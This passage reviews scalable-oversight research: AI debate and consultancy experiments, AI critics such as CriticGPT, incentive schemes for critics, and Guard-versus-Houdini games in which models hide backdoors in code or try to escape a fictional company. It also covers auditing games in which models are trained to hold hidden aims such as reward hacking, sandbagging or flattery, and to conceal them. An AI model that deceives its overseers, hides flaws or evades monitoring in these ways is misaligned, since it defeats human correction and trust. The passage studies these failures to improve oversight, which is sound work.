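In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story completely and held the debates live. Nineteen people took part as debaters and judges, including 12 members of New York University's debate team. The judge saw only the arguments and some short quotations, which the software highlighted to show that they came word for word from the story. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to accept a small penalty for another round. In 91% of debates the judge's first estimate was between 45% and 55%, so without help the judges would have been right about half the time.

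Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). The debates were about a third shorter and revealed an average of 3.5% of the story, compared with 5.8% for consultancies. Consultants quoted more per round, but a dishonest one could leave out the passage that mattered, and no one else was there to supply it. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong judgement, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

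Debate had no advantage over consultancy when the language model GPT-4 played the experts. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new material per round as the human experts did, and it was bad at deceiving judges. Judges were right more often when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%), while dishonest human consultants fooled them 40% of the time. The comparison is slightly confounded because the team added consultancies and AI sessions months after the human debates began, and the group of participants changed over that time.

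Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had more success with AI debaters. Their strongest debater was GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each argument. A second model that could not see the story picked the most persuasive version. AI judges were right 76% of the time with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% with no help. The 21 human judges, who made 953 judgements in the final test, were right 88%, 78% and 60% of the time, respectively. Letting them question the debaters between rounds did not improve their accuracy.

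One way to put these gains on a common scale is to calculate how much of the gap between no help and full access debate closes:

(accuracy with debate − accuracy with no help) / (accuracy with full access − accuracy with no help).

An AI judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed about 62% of the gap for AI judges. The figure for human judges is less certain. Khan and colleagues expected people who could read the story to score at least 89%, so debate closed between 70% and 97% of the gap.

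| Experiment | Debaters | Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, six pixels | Search program | Neural network | 59.4% (random pixels) | – | 88.9% (74.4% if the liar need not commit) | – |
| Irving and colleagues, four pixels | Search program | Neural network | 48.2% (random pixels) | – | 85.2% (59.7% if the liar need not commit) | – |
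| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | People | People | 74.8% (with extracts and five minutes with the story) | – | 72.2% | – |
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | About 50% (from first estimates) | 74% | 84% | About 92.5% (estimate) |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | About 50% (from first estimates) | 80% | 78% | About 92.5% (estimate) |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | AI | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
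| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% (estimate) |

Comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows, because the rows differ in their questions, their judges and how much of the text the judges could see.

### A hidden text or just a weaker judge

A real overseer may lack skill as well as information. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, separated the two with nine tasks of 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, general knowledge and questions about images, the judge had the same material as the debaters and usually differed only in being a weaker model. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the four judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B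 to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

When the article was hidden, every judge except Gemma 7B did better with debate than with either consultancy or no help. Gemma 7B did no better with debate than alone. All the judges did best when they could read the article.

When no article was hidden from the judge, debate still beat consultancy but lost most of its advantage over the judge answering alone. On the text-only tasks, debate helped GPT-3.5, made no significant difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro do worse. It made no significant difference on the image questions. The large gains in the earlier studies therefore seem to come mostly from giving the judge missing information, and they are weak evidence that debate helps a judge follow reasoning beyond its own ability.

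Kenton and colleagues also ran versions in which the AI chose its own answer, as an agent in training would. In open consultancy, the AI argued for its answer unopposed. In open debate, a second AI argued against it, much like a critic. The judge in open consultancy was about as likely to believe the AI when its answer was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, the judge rejected far more of the wrong answers but also doubted some of the right ones.

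A judge's overall accuracy can be a misleading guide to how useful it is for training. On the hidden-article tasks, the AI chose the right answer to 88% of questions, so a judge who always agreed with it would be right 88% of the time but would reward every wrong answer. A second judge who accepted 80% of the right answers and rejected 60% of the wrong ones would be right only about 78% of the time, but would be twice as likely to reward a right answer as a wrong one. Only the second judge's approval gives the AI a reason to prefer right answers. This may be why open debate looks more useful for training even though judges on these tasks were more accurate in open consultancy.

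### Newer models and judges with opinions

The models in those studies are now several generations old. Because the stories were fictional, judges also started without an opinion, whereas an overseer may already be sure of the wrong answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue about factual claims on COVID-19 in front of 68 people, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones. The AIs cited the reference sources they worked from.

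Over 448 debates, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debate to 70.1% after it. Over 448 consultancies, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Final accuracy was higher with debate than with consultancy by 15.2 points among judges with mainstream views and by 4.7 points among sceptics, but the difference among sceptics is not statistically significant.

Much of debate's benefit came from protecting judges who were already right. When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 49.3% still had the right answer at the end. Debate helped less when judges were confidently wrong. It corrected a third of them, while consultancy corrected 42%, though with so few cases the difference could be chance.

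*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a more recent debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and hid no text. Instead, the judges knew less than the AI about the topics, which were ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. The study collected 507 human decisions across its experiments. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with consultancy was around 50%. The improvement from debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but it took the judges from below chance to only a little above it.

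Results for AI judges were mixed. In the version without any added beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to about 79%, a change just short of statistical significance. Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a related claim that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which they interpret as a sign that corrections carry over to related questions. The p-value is 1.0, so that comparison alone doesn't persuade me.

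A weighted vote raised human judges' accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no way of combining AI judges significantly improved their group's accuracy. When similar AI judges discussed a case, a minority with the right answer switched to the wrong one more often than a minority with the wrong answer switched to the right one, even when the correct minority was more confident. The pattern reversed in groups of different models.

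These results fit Kenton and colleagues' finding that help is less dependable when nothing is hidden from the judge. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues, which found that debate without a hidden text helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### What verified quotations take care of

In the hidden-story experiments, software checked that quotations were genuine. Khan and colleagues' debaters marked each quotation, and a program labelled it as verified for the judge if it exactly matched the story. Judges were told to trust only verified quotations, although AI judges sometimes believed unverified ones anyway. A debater could still quote selectively, but the opponent had the same story and could quote the rest. The economists' result about rival advisers also assumes that the documents are genuine and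 that both advisers have the same ones.

Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations mattered by removing parts of the system. When debaters could argue but not quote, the AI judge's accuracy fell, because the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily. With quotations alone, accuracy was much higher than in the normal version. The debaters' own words therefore mostly helped the wrong side on this task. Parrish and colleagues likewise found extracts useful but not arguments. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because they make the exchange more natural for human judges and closer to how people use these models.

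They also state that their results apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Without it, a debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer is correct, and a judge who had not read the original could not tell.

The choice of questions also made the evidence easier to convey. Michael and colleagues left out questions that one or two sentences of context could settle, but both teams kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. That requirement ensures that each question has a clear answer, but it also removes any question where people can have all the evidence and still misunderstand it. A critic with a subtle flaw to report would often face that problem.

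The debaters had little searching to do, since a whole story fits easily into a language model's input, but they still sometimes missed evidence. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the debates where the judge chose wrongly, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. Khan and colleagues found that weak arguments from the honest side, usually with poorly chosen quotations, were the most common cause of error.

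Longer debates may also have failed to help because debaters could quote the text easily. Khan and colleagues tried up to six rounds, and their AI judges did best after one or two. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. The proofs rely mostly on the extra rounds, which narrow the dispute to one step, but in a story a debater can often go straight to the relevant passage. The experiments therefore test whether competition brings out evidence, but they barely test whether extra rounds can narrow a dispute.

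These results are encouraging for the copied picture as long as the critic has the source painting, which works like a verified quotation. They are much less encouraging when a critic has read in the agent's memory that a plan will disable a camera, since the overseer has no trusted program to confirm it. Khan and colleagues suggest other kinds of verification, such as simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics. They also point out that a model may know things from its training that it can't easily cite and no particular tool can easily check. Obfuscated arguments differ even more from these experiments, since neither side would know what to quote.

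### Do more persuasive debaters help the judge?

Training AIs to win debates would make them more persuasive, which is good only if it helps the honest side more than the dishonest side. Khan and colleagues tested this by making 20 debaters from four language models, varying how heavily they selected each debater's arguments for persuasiveness. The debaters played a tournament and received Elo ratings, as chess players do. A lead of 400 points means winning about ten games in eleven.

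Debaters were generally more persuasive when they had the right answer, and this advantage grew with their rating. When a debater argued against a copy of itself, judges were more accurate if the debater was highly rated. More persuasive consultants, by contrast, made judges less accurate, because the extra skill helped most when the consultant was wrong.

This makes sense when the evidence is in the text. A better debater finds better quotations, and the story contains more good quotations for the right answer. A better consultant arguing for the wrong answer is also better at leaving out contrary evidence, and has no opponent to quote it. Michael and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised judges' accuracy from 78% to 84% in debate and lowered it from 80% to 74% in consultancy, though neither change is statistically significant.

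Kenton and colleagues found a weaker effect. More persuasive debaters raised accuracy somewhat on hidden-article tasks, but showed no clear trend on text tasks where the judge had the same material as the debaters. Choosing the best of four arguments seemed to make debaters more persuasive without making judges noticeably more accurate. They considered this a mildly bad sign for training, because choosing the best of several arguments is a low-compute imitation of training.

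*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) went further and trained the debaters by having them debate themselves. It also compared debate with double consultancy, in which the judge hears a consultant for each answer but the consultants don't respond to each other.

| Questions | One consultant | Two separate consultants | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
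| Harder | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

Hearing both sides accounted for nearly all of debate's advantage over a single consultant on the easier questions, but only a little over half on the harder ones, where rebuttal may also have helped. A second consultant may be less useful on other tasks. In preliminary runs on programming problems, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that adding one did not detectably improve a larger judge and made a smaller judge worse, so a second consultant could not replace a critic who checks the work.

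AI has become much more persuasive since these experiments. In 2023, Michael and colleagues used skilled human debaters as a stand-in for powerful future AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders over 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters, even when the human experts chose their issues, researched them in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. The experts were still less persuasive after practising against the AI that had beaten them.

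The AI seems to gain its advantage by producing large amounts of information quickly. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. This makes word limits look important for debate. Khan and colleagues capped the length of their transcripts partly because AI judges preferred longer arguments even when they were worse. But a cap leaves both debaters equally free to choose misleading information. The persuasion experiments also measured whether people changed their minds, not whether they ended up closer to the truth. Their results are most clearly a concern for overseers who listen to a single AI with no opponent.

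We don't yet know how well the honest side of a debate would do against an AI that is very good at lying. The companies that made the models in these experiments had trained them to be honest, and Khan and colleagues noticed that debaters with the wrong answer often conceded. They reduced the problem by choosing plausible wrong answers and adjusting the instructions, but some of the honest side's advantage may still come from the honesty training. Carro and colleagues cite two later experiments that trained the debaters instead of only instructing them. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that models trained through debate were less likely to earn reward by tricks than models given ordinary training on an AI's feedback. Wells and colleagues (2026) found that training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

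## Experiments with AIs that criticise AI work

When the overseer can see everything the critic sees, the critic can help only by noticing something the overseer missed. Most experiments with AI critics test this kind of help. Researchers give the critic and human overseers the same material, such as a program or a passage with a summary, and count the flaws that the overseers report with and without the critic's help.

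### Critiques of summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models at OpenAI to summarise what a passage says about a given topic and to criticise such summaries. The same model did both jobs, so the critic should have had any information that the summariser had about mistakes in a summary. Paid readers listed as many flaws in each summary as they could. Half of the readers saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt or ignore.

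Readers with the critiques reported about 50% more flaws and took little extra time. They criticised 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without help, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the additional flaws were minor, and omissions were the most common type.

Readers might have reported more flaws only because they were accepting bad criticism. To check this, the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw and record what it was. Readers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without them. The writers judged 71% of the assisted readers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted readers', so the critiques barely lowered accuracy. Still, assisted readers missed more than half of the planted flaws in a task that took people ten minutes at most.

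Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise those summaries improved even faster. This would be good news if it held in general, since the critic would keep up with the agent. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to expect that. Their models had only imitated human examples, and the trend might disappear if both the agent and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning.

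### Flaws a model detects but cannot describe

A model may be able to tell that an answer is bad without being able to point to the flaw. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues had the model write two answers to each question, then chose between them in two ways. In the first, the model rated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, and the researchers kept the answer it rated less likely to contain one. In the second, the model critiqued each answer, a person judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious flaw.

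Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly. A perfect choice between two independent answers would raise this to 84%, because both are wrong only 16% of the time. If the model's own ratings raise it to 76% and its critiques raise it only to 70%, the six-point difference is a rough measure of what the model can detect but not explain. (These numbers are invented.)

For summaries, the model's ratings were more useful than its critiques, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. Ratings also did better on logic puzzles where a critique had to name a condition that the answer violated. Critiques did better on six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions. One possible reason is that the model can guess at a flaw and an outside checker will reject bad guesses, whereas its ratings are not checked.

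The gap doesn't necessarily mean that the model has identified a flaw it can't describe. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise a summary's author by writing style and rate the summary low because that person makes many mistakes, without identifying what is wrong with it. That information would be useful to an overseer, but a critic can't point to it as a flaw in the work.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a gap could distort a debate. Suppose a debater must predict the next word of an unfinished document. It may judge one word most likely because of many small statistical patterns that it can't list. If another word is easier to defend, training rewards the debater for choosing that one. The same could happen wherever pattern recognition outperforms explicit reasoning, as with the physicist who senses that an approach will get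 messy.

### A critic for code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. A human rater may not know whether a critique is correct or whether it misses something important, so the researchers had contractors insert bugs into the code and describe each one as if they had caught it in review. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing at least one bug that a good critique should mention.

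The researchers also asked the contractors to test each bug on a critic and make sure that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably subtler. They then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that a model of the contractors' preferences would rank highly. Critics trained without inserted bugs performed much worse, probably because raters disagreed more when they had no known bug to look for.

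McAleese and colleagues tested the critics on two kinds of bugs.

| | Inserted bugs | Natural bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Contractors altered ChatGPT's code | ChatGPT made the mistake and a rater noticed it |
| Likely bias of the sample | Towards bugs that an AI critic tends to miss | Towards bugs that people can spot |
| How often raters preferred the AI's critique to a person's | Over 80% | 63% |

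Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. McAleese and colleagues thought the reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and also because they did not know some of the software libraries. They acknowledged that better reviewers surely exist, but these reviewers were representative of the people who rated ChatGPT's answers for training.

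CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivial points more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to include a false claim. This is a trade-off between recall, the share of real flaws that the critic reports, and precision, the share of reported flaws that are real.

The researchers could adjust the balance without retraining the critic. They forced the critic to quote parts of the code and comment on them, generated 28 candidate critiques, and chose the one with the highest value of

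predicted human rating + (length bonus × number of quoted parts).

A larger bonus produces longer critiques, which catch more bugs but report more that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between catching real bugs and reporting false ones would be best for training an agent. People who edited CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones. They often deleted comments and less often added their own.

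In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training examples that a human rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the example with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second person found a problem that substantially lowered the rating, compared with 6% when a second person reviewed supposedly flawless examples without a critique. This comparison slightly favors CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only examples it had flagged. About three-quarters of its reports did not lead to a substantially lower rating.

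The researchers did not train an agent on ratings made with the critic's help. They assumed that catching more bugs would produce a better agent, but warned that a critic could introduce consistent biases. The programs were also short, and none had a bug spread across several files.

### When most reports are false

Even an apparently accurate critic can make mostly false reports if flaws are rare. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are flawed. A critic with 80% recall reports 16 of the flawed ones. If it also has a 5% false-alarm rate, it reports 49 of the 980 sound ones. Only 16 of its 65 reports, about 25%, are correct.

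| Case | True reports | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 1,000 outputs are flawed | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 200 of 1,000 outputs are flawed | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| 20 are flawed, and two independent critics must agree | 12.8 on average | 2.45 on average | 84% |

The effect on the agent's incentives depends on how the overseer uses the reports. Suppose a sound output is worth 10 points and a flawed one 2. If the overseer can't check the reports and scores each output at its best estimate of the output's worth, it gives about 8.0 points to an output with a report against it and about 9.97 to any other. The agent then earns an average of 8.4 points for a flawed output and 9.9 for a sound one. It therefore earns only about 1.5 points more for a sound output, even though that output is worth 8 points more.

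If the overseer can check each report, a flawed output earns an average of about 3.6 points and the difference rises to 6.4. The overseer makes 65 checks instead of 1,000. The critic is as accurate as before, but false reports now take some of the overseer's time instead of reducing the agent's reward for good work.

An overseer who can't check the critic's reports could instead impose a large penalty whenever the critic reports a flaw. The detection and false-alarm rates differ by 75 percentage points here, so by the earlier rule for rare detection, a penalty a little over 1.33 times the gain from the flaw makes honesty the better choice for the agent. A critic can therefore deter flaws even when most of its reports are wrong, but some honest work will be penalised, and the deterrent works only if the agent can't tell which 20% of flaws the critic will miss.

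#### Paying the critic to tell the truth

The critic's reward affects both error rates. If the critic is rewarded for low scores, it also gains by inventing faults that the overseer believes. Rewarding it only for faults that the overseer confirms removes the reward for obvious inventions. But if there is no penalty for rejected reports, the critic can still report every vague suspicion in case one is right.

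Suppose the critic earns r for a confirmed report and loses c for a rejected one. It gains on average from reporting when the chance of confirmation is greater than

c / (r + c).

If the reward and the charge are equal, the critic doesn't report any suspicion with less than a 50% chance of confirmation. This may be far too cautious. If the overseer loses 1 point by checking a suspicion and 50 by missing a flaw, any suspicion with more than a 2% chance of being right is worth checking. Setting the charge at one forty-ninth of the reward would make the critic report suspicions above that 2% threshold.

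Even then, the critic responds to the chance that the overseer will confirm a flaw, which may be lower than the chance that the flaw is real. Suppose the critic is 90% sure of a subtle flaw, but the overseer would recognise such a flaw only 40% of the time. The chance of confirmation is 36%, so if the penalty for an unconfirmed flaw equals the reward for a confirmed one, the critic says nothing. The penalty meant to deter invented flaws therefore also deters reports of real flaws that are hard to explain.

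CriticGPT may have moved in this direction. Its raters were told to favour accuracy and avoid trivial complaints, and reinforcement learning made it more cautious, with much higher precision and lower recall. Without the added search for longer critiques, it could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT on natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues attributed this partly to its caution and partly to its having less training.

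### Training critics on known answers

Several later projects trained critics on problems with known answers, so that rewards did not depend on what a person believes. *RefCritic* (2025) rewards a critic of mathematical solutions for correctly judging whether a solution is right and for giving feedback that helps another model improve it. The second reward discourages inventing faults, since correcting an imaginary mistake is unlikely to help. Imitating examples alone did not produce thorough critiques, but adding reinforcement learning improved both the critiques and the solutions models wrote after reading them. *Critique-RL* (2025) also uses reinforcement learning, in two stages.

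A small critic can learn a narrow task. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) trains a model with about four billion parameters to check whether part of an answer misreports data from a table. Reinforcement learning alone made the model produce malformed verdicts, so the researchers first trained it to imitate a stronger critic, then rewarded it for agreeing with verified labels. The training didn't constrain how it reasoned before giving a verdict.

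Rewarding a critic for the right verdict doesn't guarantee that it has found the right flaw. It might reject a wrong proof because of a step that was correct. Recchia and colleagues argue that most oversight experiments can't rule this out, because they record only whether the judge accepts or rejects an answer. If judges reject answers for bad reasons that happen to give the right verdict on easy questions, the method may fail on harder ones.

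They therefore assembled five sets of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language. Experts had either confirmed that each solution was correct or marked its specific errors. They obtained some flaws by selecting questions that models got wrong, and others by asking models to insert mistakes, which people then reviewed and sometimes rewrote. On some of these tasks, experts were better at finding flaws than the best models available in early 2025. That comparison is now well out of date, but researchers can still use the marked errors to check whether a critic that rejects a solution has identified what is actually wrong with it.

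*RefCritic* is somewhat reassuring on this point, because its critic could locate the wrong step in a mathematical solution even though training had rewarded only the overall verdict and the usefulness of the feedback. But mathematics is a favourable case, since the trainer knows the right answer and each step is usually either right or wrong.

### Critics that share the agent's mistakes

Requiring two critics to agree raised precision from 25% to 84% in the example above, but only because their errors were independent. Two models trained on similar data may make the same errors, and a critic may also overlook whatever the agent overlooked.

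Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' mistakes overlap. Accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would show:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The result is 0 for models whose errors are independent and 1 for models that agree completely. Their version accounts for how confident each model is in each option and does not count two different wrong answers as agreement.

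A critic can catch far fewer errors when its mistakes overlap with the agent's, even if its own accuracy is unchanged. Suppose the agent and the critic each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the critic catches an error only when it knows the right answer itself. If their mistakes are independent, they are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions, and the critic catches 90% of the agent's errors. If they agree on 91%, the measure is 0.5. They are then both wrong on 5.5% of questions, which is 55% of the agent's errors, so the critic catches only 45% of them.

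Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark 39 models' answers to difficult questions from 14 fields. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation was legitimate, since models similar to an accurate judge also tend to be accurate. But after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the model being marked, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and only 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the Llama model had scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the small Qwen model 41%.

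They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as they become more capable. If this continues, using a different company's model as the critic will provide less protection than it seems to. A copy of the agent would share even more of its mistakes, so an overseer might want two critics, a copy to reveal facts the agent conceals and a dissimilar model to catch its honest errors.

### What a critic can make up for

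An overseer may miss a flaw because it doesn't look or because it misjudges what it sees. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025) separates these two causes in an experiment based on the game Codenames. An agent sees six good words and four bad ones and gives a one-word clue. A fixed program then guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops when it picks a bad word. The true score is the number of good words the program guesses.

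The overseers are short programs with known weaknesses. The negligent overseer ignores two of the bad words. The biased overseer uses all four but halves its estimate of how similar two of them are to the clue. Each therefore tends to overrate clues that would lead the guesser to one of the two affected words.

The researchers compared three ways of training the agent. In the simplest, the overseer estimates the score without help. In the second, the agent also names the good words it expects its clue to lead to, and the overseer decides whether the guesser will pick them all. In the third, a critic can object that the guesser will pick a particular bad word before one of those targets, and the overseer checks only the critic's objections. In some runs, the agent earned extra reward for clues that the weak overseer rated more highly than a flawless overseer would. A method that works even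 when the agent is directly rewarded for fooling the overseer is more likely to work in other circumstances.

The table gives the average true score after ordinary training, followed by the score after training with the incentive to deceive.

| Method | Flawless overseer | Negligent overseer | Biased overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer alone | 3.29, 3.29 | 2.78, 1.73 | 2.69, 1.46 |
| Agent names its targets | 3.11, 3.11 | 2.70, 2.35 | 2.76, 2.38 |
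| Critic added | 2.95, 2.87 | 2.95, 2.87 | 2.60, 2.40 |

With a critic, the negligent overseer did exactly as well as the flawless one. This follows from the design, because the critic searches for bad words on behalf of both. A more informative result is that a small language model learned to act as the critic well enough for the overseer's verdicts to be 91% accurate. The critic's objections also cut the overseer's work from about nine comparisons per clue to about two, although training the critic alongside the agent took more computing power.

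The critic did not correct the overseer's bias, because a biased overseer rejects valid objections about words it underrates, and the critic gets no reward for raising them. When the agent had an incentive to deceive and had to name its targets, the true score was 2.40 with the critic and 2.38 without it. Nearly all of the improvement over the biased overseer's 1.46 therefore came from making the agent state a specific claim.

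A commenter on *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* pointed out that the game makes it hard for a critic to do harm. The strongest objection names the bad word most similar to the clue, and the true score depends on that same word, so the critic can't gain from a persuasive but irrelevant objection, whereas it might when criticising a plan or an essay. The commenter suggested adding neutral words that a critic could pass off as bad ones. Without them, the experiment tests whether critics find flaws that the overseer didn't look for, but provides little evidence about critics that invent flaws.

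### Predicting oversight of stronger models

All of these experiments measure critics and overseers at a particular level of ability. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate what happens as the agent gets further ahead. They set up four games between a Guard, which tries to oversee, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat oversight. From the results of every pairing, they gave each of up to 14 models one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. The Guard's chance of winning is

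1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating)/400)).

These ratings measure skill at one game. The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model can play at all, then rise in a straight line with general ability, and flatten again once the model plays perfectly. Skill at a simple counting game, which models played by writing programs, roughly followed this pattern.

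| Game | What the Houdini tries to do | Effect of greater general ability | Predicted success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Persuade a judge of an assigned answer | Helps the judge but not the debaters, on most question sets | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Survive as a secret killer among five villagers | Helps both, and the villagers more | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a fault in a program that still passes its tests | Helps both, and the Houdini more | 10.0% |
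| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Helps the monitor but hardly helps the Houdini | 9.4% |

A judge who flips a coin is right half the time, so the 51.7% figure for debate is barely better than chance. In the other three games, a Guard that acts at random almost never wins. The percentages therefore can't show that debate is a better method of oversight than the others.

The percentages come from a model of nested oversight, in which a trusted AI oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so each percentage is an overall chance, found by multiplying the chances of success at each step. The researchers chose the number of steps that made this overall chance largest.

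Suppose a 400-point increase in general ability adds 400 points of skill in both roles, and the final Houdini's skill equals the starting Guard's. In a single contest, the Guard wins 50% of the time. With an intermediate model halfway between the starting and final models, each Guard has a 200-point advantage and wins 76% of the time, so both steps succeed 58% of the time. With three steps, the chance that all of them succeed falls to 56%, because the extra step lowers it more than the smaller gaps raise it.

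The models' Chatbot Arena ratings ranged only from 1,103 to 1,377, a spread of 274 points, so no experiment had a 400-point gap. The predictions extend the straight lines beyond the tested models and assume that skill never levels off.

This is especially doubtful for Backdoor Code, the game most like looking for a hidden flaw. More capable models won more often as Houdinis because they more often produced a backdoor that worked. Once they had a working backdoor, they were no better at getting it past the Guard. A model that already produces a working backdoor every time can't improve in this way, so the prediction of 10.0% may be too low. It could also be too high if models stronger than those tested learn to hide backdoors better. Engels and colleagues add that many of the backdoors were obvious to people, and that real attacks can span several files.

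The models also behaved deceptively only because they were instructed to, and multiplying the chances of success at each step assumes that the steps are independent. A more basic problem is that the calculation treats a win for the Guard as if it made the opposing model trustworthy. Spotting a backdoor stops one attack, but the next step of nested oversight needs the model that wrote the backdoor to become a trustworthy overseer.

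## Tests on deliberately concealed flaws and on working agents

Testing a critic on concealed flaws is hard because nobody can count the flaws that stay concealed. Researchers therefore plant the flaw themselves. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a particular fault and not reveal it, and a second team tries to find the fault without knowing what it is. The auditors are critics of a whole model instead of a single output. They can question the model as often as they like and, in some games, read its internal activity or search its training data, so these games test fairly directly how much a critic's access helps.

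The format comes from a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave a model the hidden aim of exploiting errors in its own reward, then trained it not to reveal that aim under questioning. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four human teams found the aim. They also cite another 2025 game in which auditors who could only send prompts and read replies failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

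A human team can play each game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an AI investigator that can play repeatedly. It could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal activity. It found the hidden aim from Marks and colleagues' game in 13% of runs, and it often stopped considering alternatives after an early guess. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

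If four independent investigators each had a 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed 43% of the time. Many investigators together therefore did about as well as four independent ones would if a right answer were always recognized. Either the investigators tended to fail in the same way, or the pooling step discarded some right answers.

Anthropic found that the keys to winning were access to tools for interpreting the model's internal activity and the ability to search its training data by meaning. This agrees with the theoretical case for access. But the researchers also used this game while developing the investigator, so 42% may overstate its ability.

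### The method of planting matters more than the tool

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test from Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They planted 14 behaviours, such as giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, or writing code that works only on the test cases and presenting it as a complete solution. They planted each one by training on either documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate replies with the confession removed or by a stronger method that also penalised confessions. Using all four combinations for each behaviour gave 56 models.

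The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which had ordinary chat access and at most one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes many openings of texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
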